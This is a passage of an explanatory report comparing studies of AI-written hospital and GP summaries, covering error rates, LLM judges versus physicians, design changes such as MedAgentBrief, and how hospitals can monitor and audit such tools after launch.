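Other judges were more lenient. GPT-4o gave one summary a 5 for synthesis, citing how it grouped medical themes, while the physicians' median was 2. Having several LLMs discuss the scores did not help. In one case, two judges told to take opposing views both gave a summary a 5 for organization, and the model in charge accepted that score. The physicians' median was 3. Working alone, o3-mini also gave it a 3 because one event was out of order.

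An LLM judge's ratings can correlate well with physicians' ratings overall but poorly on a single criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. It cites a comparison of five LLM judges in which even the best judge matched clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. Separate checks matter most for thoroughness, because the judges Fox and colleagues tested were much worse at detecting omissions than false statements.

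LLM judges are still better than older automatic scores such as ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference text. Croxford and colleagues write that such scores correlate poorly with physicians' ratings. If a model changes "no fracture" to "fracture", the summary can still share nearly every word with the reference.

### UCSF's 100 hospital stays

Reviewers in UCSF's hospital study rated the overall quality of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries at an average of 3.67 out of 5 and the physicians' at 3.77. This difference could be due to chance, and the reviewers had no clear preference between the two. The AI-written summaries were more concise (4.01 against 3.70) and slightly more coherent, but less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13).

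| Errors per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

Most of the AI's extra errors were omissions. The physicians' apparent hallucinations may include things they knew about the patient but had not written in the notes.

The AI's errors were about as harmful on average as the physicians', with scores of 1.35 and 1.34. But the AI made 60 percent more errors, and reviewers gave its summaries a higher overall harm score, 0.84 out of 7 compared with 0.36 for the physicians' summaries. Both overall scores are below the level of a minor inconvenience.

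### The Dutch hospital's 292 pairs

Mehri and colleagues compared doctors' summaries with those GPT-4o wrote through Epic's hospital course tool in April 2025. Eight clinicians took part, and two of them rated each pair from 1 to 5 on three qualities.

| Median score | GPT-4o | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total out of 15 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

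The AI-written summaries matched the doctors' in total score, but they scored lower for completeness and higher for conciseness. A shorter summary does not help a family doctor who needs the treatment plan it left out. Twenty of the AI-written summaries scored 2 or less for completeness, most often because they lacked part of the clinical course or the management plan.

The correctness scores are weak evidence because the raters did not have the patients' records. They could notice a contradiction or an implausible treatment, but not a wrong dose that looked plausible. For the same reason, it is not very reassuring that they found no hallucinations. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors also read discharge summaries without the full hospital record. The study is therefore a realistic test of how a summary comes across to its reader, but not of whether it is accurate.

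The raters agreed closely on the total scores (0.87 for the AI-written summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement). But most scores were near the maximum, so the raters could agree often without distinguishing good summaries from mediocre ones.

The difference was clearer when raters were simply asked whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use. Both raters said yes to 95.5 percent of the doctors' summaries (all but 13) and 85.3 percent of the AI's (all but 43). The clinicians rating them may have recognised the AI's style or noticed problems that the three scores did not capture.

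### Imperial's 1,294 stays

Imperial's result was the most favourable to AI. Doctors approved 92 percent of the AI-written summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70 percent of those written by clinicians. They also rated the AI summaries higher for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone, and judged them less likely to contain potentially harmful mistakes or gaps. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

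With about 647 summaries in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 22 percentage points. Each stay contributed only one summary, so a difference between the groups might explain part of the gap. If the clinicians' half contained more complicated patients, their summaries would have been harder to write. Imperial College London does not say how it divided the stays or whether the raters could consult the records.

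Imperial says that the journal *JMIR AI* published the study. However, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026), the Imperial team's paper in that journal, covered only 52 stays and used GPT-4. In the final test of nine cases, doctors were willing to sign eight of the summaries, five of them only after minor changes.

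The smaller study also shows how much an approval rate depends on the answers doctors can choose from. In the first round, doctors could answer only yes or no when asked if they would sign the summary, and 53 percent of answers were yes. For the second round, the researchers improved the prompt and the choice of notes, and added the option "yes, with minor changes". Total approval rose to 82 percent, but the share of plain yes answers barely changed, at 54 percent. Some summaries may have improved enough to need only minor changes, but some of the increase probably came from the new option.

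### British general practice with simulated records

For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, seven British GPs invented 70 patient records, each with ten consultations. Between November 2023 and January 2024, GPT-4 and one of the GPs each summarised every record in about 100 words. Three GPs who had not worked on that record then rated both summaries against it.

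The GPs' summaries averaged 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's averaged 7.00. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4 still scored higher on 25 of the 70 records. There were comments about 11 mistakes in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the GPs'.

The same seven doctors, all co-authors of the study, wrote the records and the human summaries and gave the ratings. Their invented records were probably tidier than real ones, with less copied text and fewer contradictions, which would have made the task easier for both the doctors and the AI.

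### Why the verdicts differ

| | UCSF | Dutch hospital | Imperial | General practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
| Same patients for both authors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Raters had the record | Yes | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Overall verdict | No clear difference | Equal scores, less trust in AI | AI better | Doctors slightly better |
| Completeness | Doctors better | Doctors better | AI better | AI better |

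The length of the summaries probably explains some of the results for completeness. In the Dutch study, GPT-4o's summaries averaged 124 words and the doctors' averaged 204, so GPT-4o had less room for detail. At NYU Langone, the AI-drafted summaries were longer and more complete. A developer can change the length by changing the prompt, so we can't learn much from either result about what the model could do. In the general practice study, the AI and the doctors had the same word limit, which largely avoided this problem.

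The doctors' summaries also varied in quality. Imperial used summaries that clinicians had written during normal work, possibly in only a few minutes. The GPs wrote theirs for a study, after a workshop on how to write them. The Dutch researchers could use only finalised letters, which existed for 300 of the 1,065 patients discharged that week and may have been better than average.

Finally, the studies used different main measures, and a doctor can find a summary acceptable without preferring it. The GPs gave GPT-4 lower overall scores but were more willing to accept its summaries for clinical use without edits. GPT-4 would have come out ahead if that study's main measure had been approval, as it was at Imperial.

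### Why published error rates cannot be compared directly

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. The rates vary partly because studies count different things. Suppose reviewers check 100 summaries, each with 20 sentences and 60 claims. They find 30 errors in 25 of the summaries, and three of the errors could cause permanent harm.

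| Way of reporting the same errors | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of claims with an error | 0.5% |
| Share of sentences with an error | 1.5% |
| Average errors per summary | 0.3 |
| Share of summaries with any error | 25% |
| Share of summaries with a seriously harmful error | At most 3% |

The company that makes the tool could truthfully advertise an error rate of 0.5 percent even though a quarter of the tool's summaries are wrong.

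The real studies differ in the same way. Pimenta and colleagues' 2025 study of consultation notes gives a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent and an omission rate of 3.45 percent. In UCSF's emergency study, 42 percent of GPT-4's summaries contained a hallucination and 47 percent an omission. The first hallucination rate is a share of sentences and the second a share of whole summaries. If each sentence has a probability p of containing a hallucination, and errors occur independently, the chance that a document of n sentences has at least one is:

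1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sentence independently has a 1.47 percent chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that a document contains at least one is 14 percent for 10 sentences, 26 percent for 20 and 45 percent for 40. At 37 sentences it is 42 percent, the same as for the emergency summaries. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult cases, which would lower the share of documents affected. If hallucinations always came in pairs, only about 14 percent of 20-sentence documents would contain any.

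The emergency study's rate can also be calculated per sentence. GPT-4's summaries had a median of 235 words, or perhaps 15 sentences, which makes about 1,500 sentences in total. Kornblith and colleagues list 48 hallucinations, or about 3.2 per 100 sentences. Fifteen of these were guesses at text that software had removed from the research copy of the notes because it might identify the patient. A hospital's own tool would work from the full text, without these gaps. Excluding those 15, the rate is 2.2 per 100 sentences, about one and a half times Pimenta's figure instead of nearly 30 times.

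Omission rates are even harder to convert because the total has to come from the source, such as all the sentences in the consultation or all the facts a reviewer considers important. If a consultation has 100 sentences, a rate of 3.45 percent means three or four are missing from the note. The same number of omissions from a list of 20 important facts would be a rate of 15 to 20 percent.

Two-thirds of GPT-4's emergency summaries had at least one error, but at most 3 percent had one with the potential for permanent harm. Pimenta and colleagues set a lower threshold, counting a hallucination as serious if it could affect diagnosis or treatment. They found serious hallucinations in about 0.65 percent of all sentences. If the errors were independent, about one 20-sentence note in eight would contain at least one.

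## Design changes that reduce errors

Developers can change what a summary tool reads, how they instruct the model, and what happens to the text before a clinician sees it. A change only helps if it addresses the cause of the error. If a summary omits a repeat lung scan because the model never received the radiology report, a different prompt won't fix the omission. Giving the model ten more years of notes will probably make the problem worse if it already had the report and left the scan out.

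Most changes also have a cost:

| Change | What it should reduce | What it can increase |
|---|---|---|
| Wider input | Omissions of facts the model never received | Unnecessary detail, facts overlooked in long text |
| Narrower, better-chosen input | Unnecessary detail | Omissions |
| Prompt for one specialty and task | Irrelevant content, omissions that matter to that reader | Omissions that matter to other readers |
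| Fixed template | Omissions of routine items | Invented or padded text under empty headings |
| Medications and results from structured data | Wrong doses and values | Outdated entries, numbers without an explanation |
| List of must-include facts | Omissions of the listed items | Unnecessary detail, neglect of unlisted facts |
| Separate check after drafting | Unsupported claims | Loss of true statements |
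| Length limit | Unnecessary detail | Omissions |

Hospitals usually adopt several of these at once, so there is little evidence about the effect of any one alone.

### Stanford's pre-visit and nursing pilots

Two-thirds of the summaries in Stanford's ear, nose and throat pilot were usable, compared with one in eight in its nursing pilot. In the six-week ear, nose and throat pilot, software prepared histories for three doctors before they saw 29 patients. Each history covered the patient's symptoms, medications, imaging results and reason for referral. In the nursing pilot, six nurses rated the drafts for correctness, completeness, conciseness and potential harm.

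The clinic's task was probably easier than the nursing tool's, because a specialist usually sees a referred patient about one problem, which another doctor has often already described in a note. The nursing tool had to select the important measurements from a whole shift. Its developers based the prompt on their definition of an ideal note for a patient with acute chest pain, so it would be a poor guide for summarizing the care of someone recovering from a hip operation.

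Shah and colleagues write that the nursing summaries needed significant changes to both the prompt and the data. Both pilots showed a need for data retrieval designed for each task and real-time access to the record. The team also concluded that people who do the work should help refine the prompt and that the summary should appear in software they already use. Shah and colleagues do not report how many nursing summaries would have been usable after these changes, so the pilots provide better evidence about the problems than about how to fix them.

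### Prompts for one specialty and task

A prompt that names the reader's specialty and task should help the model choose relevant facts, but the evidence for this is thin. The Dutch hospital used one prompt for every specialty, and Mehri and colleagues found that most departments' summaries were of similar quality. They think department-specific prompts might still improve the results, but they did not test any.

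*Tailoring Discharge Summaries to Health Care Providers' Needs* (Deschepper, Rogge and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium for writing prompts around what each reader needs. The method starts with a workshop for staff from several disciplines. When they evaluated GPT-4o's summaries of clinical letters, Deschepper and colleagues found that vague prompts made both the summaries and the raters' scores more variable. This supports writing clear prompts, but it does not show that each specialty needs its own prompt.

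A specialised prompt can also make a summary leave out something important. For example, a cardiology summary might omit the depression that explains why a patient stopped taking his heart tablets. *Dual-stage and Lightweight Patient Chart Summarization for Emergency Physicians* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, a short list of critical facts followed by a paragraph about the current complaint. An important fact can then still appear in the list if the model wrongly leaves it out of the paragraph as irrelevant. The developers scored the summaries with an LLM judge, but such judges often miss omissions, so the scores are weak evidence about them.

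### Templates and must-include lists

A template gives every summary the same headings, so readers learn where to find the medications or the follow-up plan, and an empty heading shows that something is missing. But a heading can also lead the model to write something just to fill the section. It may write "no known allergies" under "Allergies" when nobody asked the patient. The design in *EHRSummarizer* (2026) combines predefined sections with an instruction to state when relevant information is unavailable or uncertain. Templates also have no obvious place for unusual facts, such as a patient's refusal of blood transfusions.

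A list of must-include facts is stricter than a general instruction to be complete. A hospital might require every discharge summary to cover allergies, blood thinners, pending results and follow-up appointments. Software can then check each item separately, which worked better in Fox and colleagues' tests than asking whether anything was missing. The list needs to be short, or it will add as much unnecessary detail as the general instruction.

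No standard list can anticipate everything that matters for a particular patient. A system like OmitEHR could propose additions before the summary appears, but someone would have to screen them. In the test by Lin and colleagues, both clinicians agreed with only 28 percent of its proposals.

### Length limits

A strict length limit can force omissions even if the model correctly identifies every relevant fact. Suppose a patient has 20 relevant facts and the model uses eight words for each. A 100-word limit leaves room for only 12 facts, so the summary omits eight. If the model uses five-word phrases instead, all 20 fit. It is therefore safer to ask for terse wording first and to lower the limit only if the summaries are still too long.

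In the Dutch and UCSF studies, the AI's summaries were more concise but less complete than the doctors'. Neither study varied the length limit. A proper test would use the same model to summarize the same patients' records under two length limits, then count the relevant facts in each summary.

### Medications and results from structured data

Software can copy a dose or laboratory value directly from the EHR's tables into the summary, so the model cannot mistype it. The Taiwanese nursing tool now does this with vital signs.

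Copying values from a table also copies its errors, so an outdated medication list will put the wrong drug in the summary. A low potassium result also means little to the next doctor without the reason it was low. A summary therefore needs to draw on the notes as well as the tables, with some way to deal with conflicts between them.

Those conflicts are still difficult for software to detect. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) tests EHR-Inspector, an LLM-based system that compares notes with structured tables. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system had an F1 score of about 0.75 under the more lenient of two scoring methods. The score fell when it processed a whole note at once instead of in segments. That comparison isolates one design change, but it measures how well the software checks notes, not how much structured data improves a summary.

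### How MedAgentBrief works

MedAgentBrief, which Stanford built to write hospital course summaries, combines several of these changes. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe how it works:

1. **Draft.** The model writes a first version from the admission note and the last progress note.
2. **Refine.** It goes through the other progress notes one at a time, in date order. It adds important information from each and tags every new statement with the note it came from.
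3. **Check.** It reviews the summary for unsupported claims and tries to remove or correct them.
4. **Link.** Software turns the tags into links to the source notes.

A woman admitted with pneumonia might develop an irregular heartbeat on the third day. If the last progress note mentions only the pneumonia, so will the first draft. When the refining step reaches the note from day three, it should add the irregular heartbeat and a link to that note. Because the model reads each note separately, it is less likely to miss one in the middle of a long stay.

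The finished summary follows a template with a one-line introduction, a short narrative and a section for each of the patient's problems. In the *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary*, for example, the introduction gives a man's relevant history and reasons for admission, and the narrative covers his treatment.

Each revision in this process could remove or alter a correct statement. The model also reads the final note before most of the earlier ones, so it could replace the latest plan with one that doctors had abandoned.

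Grolleau and colleagues compared the MedAgentBrief workflow with a single prompt that contained all the notes. For each of 30 patients, senior doctors chose three facts that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. Ten LLMs then voted on whether each of the 90 facts appeared. GPT-4o's summaries included 48 percent of the facts with the single prompt and 65 percent with MedAgentBrief. Every other model tested also included more of the facts with the workflow, but it cost more and took longer.

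The checking step probably does not explain this gain, because removing unsupported claims does not add missing facts. Reading the notes one by one is a more likely cause, but Grolleau and colleagues tested only the complete workflow. The result is also not evidence for must-include lists, because the doctors used the facts to score the summaries and did not give them to the model.

About a third of the key facts were still missing from GPT-4o's summaries. Some of these may never have been in the notes, because the doctors chose the key facts from the original discharge summaries. The LLMs also found contradictions at rates of 10 to 25 percent, depending on the model and method. One summary described a patient as starting the blood thinner apixaban, when doctors had switched the patient to it from another blood thinner, fondaparinux. The next doctor would not know to ask whether fondaparinux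 had failed.

### The ten-week pilot

Stanford then tried MedAgentBrief, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital from 1 August to 11 October 2025. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that the unit's 11 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in hospital care) received drafts for all their patients by email each morning. They could use, edit or ignore them.

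The doctors used AI-written text in 219 of the unit's 384 discharges (57 percent) during the pilot. They gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2.

The true rates could be higher because, although the doctors knew the patients, nobody checked every claim against the record. The sample also favours summaries the doctors found useful, because they gave feedback on 88 of the 219 they used and only 12 of the 165 they did not use. Some of the unused summaries may have had worse errors.

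The doctors also rated the harm that each summary could cause if nobody edited it. They saw no potential for harm in 88 of the 100 summaries and potential for mild harm in 11, though they considered the harm unlikely in nine of those 11. They judged that one summary would probably cause moderate harm, and reported no severe harm. Stanford University's news story gives the number with potential for mild harm as 21, but the ratings would then add up to 110 for 100 summaries.

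The case rated moderate concerned antibiotics. The summary correctly stated that the patient had changed from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but it did not mention that the nine-day course was already complete or that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader could easily conclude that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk.

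MedAgentBrief's checking step could not be expected to catch this problem, because the statement about the change was true and a link to the source would have confirmed it. Requiring summaries to give the purpose and end date of every antibiotic might have prevented the omission, though it would have made each summary slightly longer.

Links also do little to prevent errors in the order of events, another common problem. In *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*, Liang, Colston and colleagues analysed comments from a separate Stanford pilot in which 26 clinicians generated 783 inpatient summaries. The clinicians particularly valued the citations, but the summaries still handled time poorly.

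### Burnout and time saved

During the MedAgentBrief pilot, doctors' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but only ten doctors answered surveys both before and after, and other changes on the unit could also have contributed. Their ratings of mental workload fell from 57.5 to 52.3 out of 100, which could be due to chance.

The EHR's time logs showed much smaller savings than the ten-plus minutes per summary that doctors thought they were saving. Of the seven doctors with earlier data, five became up to 2.9 minutes faster and two became up to 1.5 minutes slower. The Stanford researchers think that correcting a draft feels easier than writing one. April Liang, a hospitalist who worked on the study, said she saved little time but valued a draft that drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which was not the reason for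 the stay but mattered to the family doctor.

According to epocrates, the researchers warn that this relief could disappear if hospitals respond by giving doctors more patients.

The pilot had no comparison group of summaries produced without the checking step, so it cannot show whether that step kept hallucinations to 2 percent or whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would have produced just as few without it. Stanford kept using MedAgentBrief until April 2026, when it replaced the tool with a similar one from its EHR supplier.

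### Does a separate check help?

*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The system filters the notes, drafts a summary, identifies doubtful sentences and rewrites only those, which limits the damage a rewrite can do. Another component determines whether to repeat the correction or stop.

AgenticSum finds doubtful sentences partly by measuring how much of the model's attention went to the notes:

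Source reliance = attention to the patient's notes ÷ attention to all earlier text

The software averages this ratio over the words in a sentence. A low value means the model relied more on what it had just written than on the notes. A high value does not guarantee accuracy, because a model can attend to a passage and still misread it. The system therefore also asks a model whether the notes support the sentence.

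On two public sets of clinical notes, AgenticSum produced better summaries than single-pass prompting. Piya and Beheshti tested its parts and found that correction helped most, while filtering the notes did not help consistently. The filter scores each sentence in isolation, so it cannot account for what the reader needs. Its published formula would give every sentence the same score, because each word's attention weights add up to 1, so the software presumably uses a variant.

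Automatic checking and correction can also remove errors from answers to medical questions, a different task from summarising. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), the first answers contained 284 confirmed hallucinations. After this step, 32 answers, or 1.7 percent of the total, still had a genuine error. The improvement is large, but somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because one answer can contain several hallucinations.

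The checker was the weak point because only 45 to 51 percent of the claims it rejected were real hallucinations. The rest were sound. In a patient summary, rejecting a sound claim could delete a real allergy. The tool would then produce fewer unsupported claims but more omissions, and a study that counted only hallucinations would report an improvement.

Adding more models does not reliably reduce hallucinations. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compared the explanations one copy of a model gave for its answers with those from several copies working together as a panel, in a debate or in layers. Of 36 comparisons, 12 showed a clear difference. Hallucinations fell in four of these, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight. Increasing the panel from three copies to seven did not help either.

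Choosing a better model for the final step reduced errors. Jang and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to write the final answer from text that copies of Qwen3-32B had already produced. On questions about patients' discharge notes, the share of claims that contradicted the notes fell from 4.2 to 2.3 percent. All but the smallest of the four models also made fewer errors after seeing which of their statements were wrong. A developer may therefore gain more from a checker that identifies specific errors than from several models that discuss the whole text.

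Developers also have to decide what the software does after it finds a doubtful statement. Rewriting the sentence automatically may hide the problem from the clinician, while withholding the whole summary leaves the clinician with nothing to use. Bedi and colleagues found that rejecting summaries to meet a set limit on hallucinations would discard 28 to 84 percent of them, including many with no hallucinations. CARE met the same limit by marking 8 to 24 percent of sentences and keeping the rest of the draft. In a 20-sentence summary, the clinician would have about two to five sentences to check.

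## Monitoring a summary tool in daily use

A test before launch shows how a summary tool performs with one model, one set of notes and one group of users. All of these change once the tool is in daily use, so a hospital has to keep measuring the tool's performance.

### What changes after launch

The model's supplier may update or withdraw it. A new version may write shorter summaries or handle dates differently, even though the hospital has changed nothing.

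The notes also change. If a cardiology clinic moves its treatment plans from the notes to a separate form, a tool that reads only notes will stop receiving them, and its summaries will lack the plans with no error message. As a patient's record grows, a fixed limit on input covers a smaller share of it. The assistant that Griot and colleagues built for Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, adds up to 20 of the hospital's own documents to each prompt, within a limit of 50,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 words.

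Users' questions change as new groups start using a summary tool. Saint-Luc's pilot involved 28 senior physicians, but nurses, students and other physicians joined when the hospital made the assistant generally available in May 2025. Note writing then rose from 15 to 21 percent of conversations, and searches for specific information rose from 29 to 37 percent. Tests based on the pilot's questions would no longer have matched what people were asking.

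Shah and colleagues warn that clinicians may also check less carefully as they get used to AI-written text. More errors would then affect patients' care, even if the tool made no more than before. The researchers recommend tracking both the quality of the output and how often users open the source documents.

### How Stanford monitors ChatEHR

Stanford divides its monitoring into three parts:

| | What Stanford tracks for ChatEHR | What this can miss |
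|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Response times, errors, timeouts, number of users and sessions, types of data used | Summaries that arrive quickly but are wrong |
| Performance | Common tasks, user ratings, unsupported claims in a sample of summaries | Omissions |
| Impact | Clinical or operational benefit, cost of the models | Whether the estimated time savings are real |

Stanford also uses the platform for seven "automations", each of which performs one fixed task, such as finding patients who may qualify for hospice care. Because the task never changes, the team can keep a set of reference cases for it. Each case contains a patient's record, the prompt and an answer that clinicians have checked. The team reruns these cases whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a model, then uses the scores to decide whether to switch.

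Rerunning the tool on saved records would not detect a change in the notes, so the team periodically extracts some of the reference patients' records again and compares them with the saved copies. If the new copy lacks a type of note that the old one had, either the software has stopped retrieving it or staff now record the information elsewhere.

Shah and colleagues describe these checks only for the automations. Users of the chat tool can ask anything, so no set of cases could cover every request. Instead, software sorts the logged questions by task. It found 849 groups, and the largest, requests for summaries, made up 30 percent of questions. When two clinicians checked 100 questions, they agreed with the software's choice of medical task 73.5 percent of the time on average, so the figures for individual tasks include many questions that belong under other tasks.

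Since summaries are so common, a hospital could keep reference cases for a few typical requests and use them to check the tool after updates. It would need to run each case several times, because a tool can produce different summaries of the same record, as Epic's did at Mount Sinai. A single changed summary therefore does not prove that an update caused a problem.

Stanford measured accuracy by having an LLM judge count the unsupported claims in summaries from a 10 percent sample of conversations. The judge flagged an average of 2.33 claims per summary. Some of these may be false alarms, but a rise in the average would still be a useful warning if the false alarm rate stays the same.

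This works only if the judge stays the same. If Stanford switched to a stricter judge, the average could rise even if the summaries were no worse. The team could separate the two effects by having the new judge rescore a batch of old summaries. Because the judge does not count omissions, an update that made summaries shorter could appear to improve the tool even if it omitted important facts more often.

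Impact is the hardest part to measure. Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR could save $2.2 million of clinicians' time a year, based on 100 daily users who each ask three questions and save ten minutes per question. The ten-minute saving is an assumption, and doctors in the MedAgentBrief pilot saved much less time than they believed. If the true saving were two minutes, the estimate would fall to about $440,000. The calculation also counts every question as a benefit, so the estimate would rise if poor answers made users ask twice.

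### User ratings

ChatEHR users can give each response a thumbs up or thumbs down, and describe the error if they choose thumbs down. About 5 percent of users give feedback, or roughly 54 of the 1,075 people who completed the training. One-third of the feedback is negative.

Ratings can help a hospital decide which tasks to investigate first. Users approved of 95.6 percent of the rated responses about barriers to discharge, but only 72.6 percent of those summarising a patient's clinical history. Shah and colleagues do not report how many ratings each task received, so some of the differences between tasks could be due to chance. A high approval rate is also weak evidence of completeness, because users have no reason to object to omissions they don't notice.

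Saint-Luc's experience shows how quickly ratings can dry up:

| | Pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One month | 8 May to 13 October 2025 |
| Users | 28 | 1,028 |
| Ratings | 47 | 190 |
| Share of replies rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |
| Negative ratings | 22 (47%) | 100 (53%) |

If people had kept rating replies as often as in the pilot, the hospital would have received almost 1,200 ratings in routine use. Griot and colleagues think the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and gave more feedback because they knew researchers were studying them. The small rise in the share of negative ratings could easily be due to chance, so it does not show whether the assistant got worse.

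Griot and colleagues suggest that clinicians don't give feedback because they are busy, nothing requires them to respond, and a reply that is good enough is rarely worth an extra click. Choosing a reason or writing a comment takes even more clicks. During the pilot, 18 of the 47 ratings came with a comment, and 13 of those were negative.

The comments were more useful than the ratings, and sometimes contradicted them. One physician gave a thumbs up but complained that the assistant left out the exact measurements from a patient's eye muscle surgery. This summary would count as a success by its rating alone. Another physician reported a hallucination because the assistant mentioned that doctors were considering palliative care. The doctors were considering it, but nobody had written it in the record, so correcting the record would be more useful than changing the model.

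Omissions were the most common specific complaint in the pilot, with six reports. There were two reports of factual errors and one of a hallucination. These numbers cannot be turned into error rates because physicians rated so few replies.

A hospital can make rating easier, for example by requiring fewer clicks. Griot and colleagues also suggest recording indirect signs of quality, such as the time until the user's next question. These signs are ambiguous. A doctor may ask another question immediately because the first answer was poor, or because it was good enough to raise a new point. Griot and colleagues conclude that ratings may not be enough for continuous supervision. They suggest that hospitals also review a systematic sample of conversations and use a second model to look for unsafe answers.

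### Why few edits do not mean few errors

A doctor edits and signs each hospital course summary, so software can also monitor the tool by comparing its draft with the signed text, with no extra work for the doctor.

This comparison can correct a misleading usage figure. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* examined 919 replies by 100 physicians, though replying is a different task from summarising. The physicians started from the AI draft in 58 percent of replies but kept a large part of its text in 43 percent of those, so only about a quarter of all replies relied heavily on the draft.

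The amount of editing is still a poor measure of accuracy. A doctor may leave a draft alone because it is correct, because the mistake is hard to see, or because there was no time to read it. A doctor may also heavily edit a correct summary to suit personal taste. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited most of the drafts but left most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations in place.

Edits can also make a document worse. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* studied a tool that comments on notes clinicians have already written. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of the 1,469 encounters. The tool made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Counting edits in this study could not have distinguished useful changes from harmful ones.

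To interpret an edit, a reviewer needs the unedited draft, the signed text and the record. Suppose the record shows that a patient takes 5 mg of apixaban twice a day:

| Dose in the draft | Dose in the signed text | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 5 mg | The draft was correct |
| 2.5 mg | 5 mg | The doctor corrected the model's error |
| 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg | The doctor missed the model's error |
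| 5 mg | 2.5 mg | The doctor made an error, or knew of a change that was not in the record |
| Missing | 5 mg | The doctor corrected an omission |
| Missing | Missing | The doctor missed the omission or thought the dose unnecessary |

The hospital needs the record to tell the first row from the third, because the doctor made no edit in either. It also needs the draft to tell the first row from the second; otherwise, it would not know that the model had made a mistake. Many systems overwrite a draft as the doctor types, so the hospital needs to save a copy first.

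The hospital should also save the prompt and the model version. The record may change after the model writes the summary, and a reviewer who reads the record a month later could blame the model for missing a result that arrived the day after the summary was written. Saint-Luc's system can trace every response to the model version that produced it. Chart summaries have no signed version, so the hospital can compare them only with the record.

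### Usage figures and incident reports

A sudden drop in use, like the one Lin describes in Hartford's clinics, can reveal a problem that nobody has reported. But people may also stop using a tool because it loads slowly or its button has moved.

Clinicians may keep using a fast tool without noticing its errors, so steady use is not evidence of accuracy. Changes in who uses the tool can also distort its ratings. If dissatisfied doctors stop using it, the approval rate will rise even if the summaries are no better.

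Incident reports help find serious errors, because staff are more likely to report events that harmed a patient or nearly did, but they are a poor guide to how common errors are. They also reveal an error in a summary only if someone connects the event with the summary. If a summary omits a repeat lung scan and the patient develops cancer a year later, the report may describe a missed appointment without mentioning AI. The hospital could make the link easier to spot by asking on its incident form whether staff had used an AI-written summary, and by keeping the original text.

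### How many summaries to audit

In an expert audit, clinicians compare a sample of summaries with the full record. Of these signals, only the audit directly covers unsupported claims, omissions and unnecessary detail. Its main weaknesses are cost and disagreement between reviewers, so the hospital should have two clinicians review at least some of the same summaries.

A hospital that wants to know the overall error rate must audit a random sample of summaries. Auditing only the summaries that users complained about would make the tool look worse than it is. A separate sample of risky cases, such as patients on blood thinners, is a good way to look for serious errors, but the two samples should not be mixed.

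An audit that finds no serious errors can still be consistent with a worrying rate. If a proportion p of all summaries contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. It is approximately 3/n:

| Summaries audited with no serious error | Highest plausible rate |
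|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% |

ChatEHR produced about 7,000 summaries in 12 weeks. If a hospital audited 100 of them and found no serious errors, up to about 210 of the 7,000, or 3 percent, could still contain one. This estimate assumes that the auditors notice every serious error in the sample. If they notice only half, the highest plausible rate doubles to about 6 percent.

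Detecting a change takes even more work. Suppose that 10 percent of summaries have an important omission before a model update and 15 percent do afterwards. The number of summaries to audit in each period is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a change that is due to chance to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. If each review takes ten minutes, the workload is:

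| Change in the error rate | Summaries in each period | Hours of review in each period |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | About 200 | 33 |
| From 10% to 15% | About 690 | 115 |
| From 10% to 12% | About 3,840 | 640 |

Ten minutes is probably too short for a patient with a long record. An audit of 100 summaries before an update and 100 after it would detect a rise from 10 to 15 percent less than one time in five, so a hospital that finds no clear difference has learned little about whether a rise of that size occurred.

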